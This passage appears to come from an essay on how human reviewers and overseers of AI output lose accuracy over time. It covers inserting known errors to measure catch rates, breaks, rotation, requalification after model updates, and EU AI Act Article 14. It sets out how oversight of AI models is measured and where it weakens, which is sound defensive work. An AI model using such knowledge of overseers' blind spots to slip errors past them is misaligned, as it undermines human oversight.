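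Comparing reviewers with one another is a separate problem, because their scores may differ by luck. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.2 million insertions seen by 728 screeners over four years. They calculated reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people rather than luck. On average, it took 125 insertions per screener to reach a reliability of 0.7, 214 for 0.8 and 481 for 0.9. They consider 0.7 enough for a first indication, but recommend at least 0.8 when the score has consequences for the person. If a firm made Marek retrain because of his score on 62 errors, it might be penalising him for bad luck.

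### Realism, cost and false alarms

Inserted errors can be too easy to spot. Riz à Porta and colleagues found that airport screeners judged 34% of inserted threats unrealistic. Screeners judged 65% unrealistic when the system had placed the threat on loose items in a tray, such as a gun on a small purse, and 8% when the threat was inside a bag.

Buser and colleagues compared screeners' scores on inserted threats with their results in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who caught more inserted threats also did better on the covert tests. The researchers estimated that a screener with a 79% chance of passing a covert test would have about an 85% chance if her insertion score were one standard deviation higher. But screeners caught a larger share of the inserted threats than of the real items, so insertion scores can be used to compare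 screeners but not to estimate how many real threats each would catch.

Errors the model made will look more realistic than invented ones, but the firm knows only about the ones somebody caught, so a test built from them leaves out the errors everyone missed. To find those, an expert could recheck entries that the reviewer accepted. If a reviewer rejects 40 wrong entries in a month and accepts 1,000 entries, and the expert finds 20 errors among the accepted ones, the reviewer caught 40 of 60 errors, or 67%. If she caught 80% of the inserted errors in the same month, the inserted errors were probably too easy.

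Reviewers may also learn to recognise the inserted errors. Screeners' catch rate rose over the four years of Buser's study, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the screeners had become more skilled or had seen the same pictures too often. So, as with anchor items, the firm should show each reviewer an inserted error only once. It also needs varied errors, because practice at spotting wrong tax codes may not help reviewers notice a duplicated payment.

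Feedback can also cause mistakes. A screener who learns that a suspicious object isn't one of the system's test images may assume that the bag is safe. If Marek flags an entry that the firm didn't insert, the software should send it for a second look rather than tell him it wasn't a test.

The biggest drawback of inserting errors may be false alarms. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 entries are wrong, and that a reviewer catches 12 of them while wrongly questioning 1% of the good entries. With inserted errors, she catches 16 but questions 4% of the good ones. The firm catches four more errors but makes about 29 more needless checks, which is worthwhile only if catching an error is worth more than about seven needless checks. False alarms hardly rose in the letter experiments, but a T is unmistakable once someone has seen it. A correct argument in a model's report can look wrong, so reviewers of AI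 output may raise more false alarms than the students did.

### Practice, scored forecasts and second reviewers

Evaluators could practise on outputs with known answers before their verdicts count. This should reduce the influence of a few lucky or unlucky answers at the start. The practice set should contain about as many errors as real work does, since people use it to learn how carefully to search. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues gave their students 40 or 50 practice displays for this reason. But every student practised, so the experiments can't show how much it helped. For people evaluating AI, practice is a reasoned proposal, and the research on complacency suggests it won't keep them alert for months.

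Another proposal is to have evaluators forecast how a model will do and score their forecasts. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0, so lower is better. On the firm's 200 invoices, of which the model gets 140 right, Dana's forecast of 90% for every invoice scores 0.25. A forecast of 70% for every invoice scores 0.21. Someone who forecasts 95% for printed invoices and 45% for handwritten ones scores 0.15, so forecasters do better if they know where the model fails as well as how often. The evidence that this would improve people's judgment is indirect. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, people reacted to a model's record only when they learned the right answers, and in the study of belief updating, people adjusted to results too slowly.

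A fresh reviewer could work beside an experienced one and catch errors that the veteran overlooks out of habit. If each caught 80% of errors and their mistakes were independent, together they would catch 96%. If the newcomer caught only a quarter of what the veteran missed, they would catch 85%. Studies of paired searchers suggest that the lower figure may be more realistic. In Wolfe's experiments, when one person missed a target, the other tended to miss it too, although Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues cite another study in which a second searcher helped. Those pairs had similar experience. A newcomer and a veteran could plausibly miss different errors, but this proposal, too, rests on reasoning.

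### Breaks, rotation and updates

European rules limit screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray inspection. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) reports that this limit doesn't come from research on X-ray screening. In the paper's four-month study at an airport, 22 screeners worked for up to an hour at a time while 19 kept to about 20 minutes. The two groups caught 85.5% and 85.7% of inserted threats. In the longer sessions, the catch rate fell over time only when screeners had many images to inspect per minute, which they coped with by speeding up.

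The screeners could stop when they felt tired, and their sessions averaged 35 minutes, so the study doesn't show that a compulsory hour would be safe. But *Why stop after 20 minutes?* also found no decline over a simulated hour of screening, with or without breaks. The breaks did reduce distress, so they are worth offering for that reason alone. For accuracy, limiting how many outputs a reviewer handles per minute may matter more than limiting how long she works.

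These studies cover minutes, but someone who supervises the same model every day may change over months. The proposal to move reviewers between models or tasks every few months is based on reasoning. The closest evidence is from the flight simulator experiment, where people stayed more alert when the automation's reliability kept changing, but they did the same job throughout.

One objection to rotation is that it removes experienced people, who can notice problems that others miss, such as the wrong insect names or GPT-4o's odd behaviour. Bringing in many newcomers at once can also unsettle everyone's standards.

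The objection is strongest against moving people out of their subject. An accountant's knowledge of tax is useful with any model, while her knowledge of how one model behaves may stop being useful after the next update. The firm could therefore keep Marek on invoices but rotate him between models, moving one reviewer at a time so that someone who knows the current model always remains. It could also base the decision on his catch rate. If he still catches 80% of inserted errors after a year, the firm would lose his experience for no clear gain by moving him. If he catches only 60%, he is missing more of the model's mistakes despite his experience, which is a reason to move him.

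Reviewers could requalify after an update. Bansal's game gives this some support, since players had to relearn Marvin's errors after an update, but it didn't test requalification, so this too is a proposal based on reasoning. If reviewers had to catch at least 44 of 62 inserted errors to pass, about 3% of those with a true catch rate of 80% would fail, and about 5% of those with a true rate of 60% would pass.

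On the day of an update, nobody has yet collected the new model's errors, so a test built from the old model's errors could pass a reviewer who would miss the new ones. The firm would have to have experts recheck more work at first, collect the errors they find, and test reviewers a few weeks later.

### What each role should record

The protocol below is a proposal. Experiments support its use of inserted errors, while most of the rest follows from how exposure affects judgment.

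| Role | What to record | When to distrust the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | Outputs seen and hours spent with this version; earlier versions used; the setup; an estimate before testing and another after | It rests on a few outputs, comes from one setup, or follows a series of forecasts that were all too high or all too low |
| Red-teamer | Hours spent; methods tried; when each finding came; time spent with the previous model | Nothing was found in a short search, every method came from older models, or new findings were still arriving at the end |
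| Overseer | Outputs reviewed in total and since the last update; outputs per hour; share approved; share of inserted errors caught | The catch rate has fallen, the pace has risen, or the model has changed since the last check |

For an evaluator, a count of outputs shows when a verdict rests on a trial as short as Dana's six invoices.

A red-teamer who finds nothing can calculate an upper limit on the success rate. After *n* independent attempts without a success, that limit is about 3/*n* at 95% confidence. After 300 failed attempts, the rate could still be as high as 1%, which would produce about ten successes in 1,000 attempts. The limit applies only to the methods the red-teamer tried.

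An overseer's approvals are stronger evidence that a model is doing well when she also catches most of the errors inserted to test her. If she approves 97% of the model's actions, the model is probably doing well if she catches 80% of the inserted errors, but not necessarily if she catches only 20%.

An organisation that distrusts a verdict can still use it. It can ask someone with a different history of using the system to judge the same outputs, or wait for more results before acting. If it can't wait, it should at least report how long the person who gave the verdict had used the system, so that readers can take that into account.

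### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including some used in hiring and credit decisions. As adopted in 2024, Article 14 requires providers to design and supply these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, decide not to use their output, and stop them. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of a tendency they may have to rely too much on the output, which the article calls automation bias.

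Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the act in July 2026, these duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by product-safety laws, such as the rules on lifts. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

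The 2024 text of Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not require anyone to check, after a set number of hours or outputs, whether an overseer still notices errors. The amended act provides for European Commission guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, which would be a natural place to request records of each overseer's exposure to the system and the share of errors they catch.

Awareness of automation bias may not do much on its own to keep overseers accurate. In the flight simulator, people became complacent even though they knew the computer could fail. A provider could also explain the bias clearly to every overseer without anyone learning how many errors they catch.
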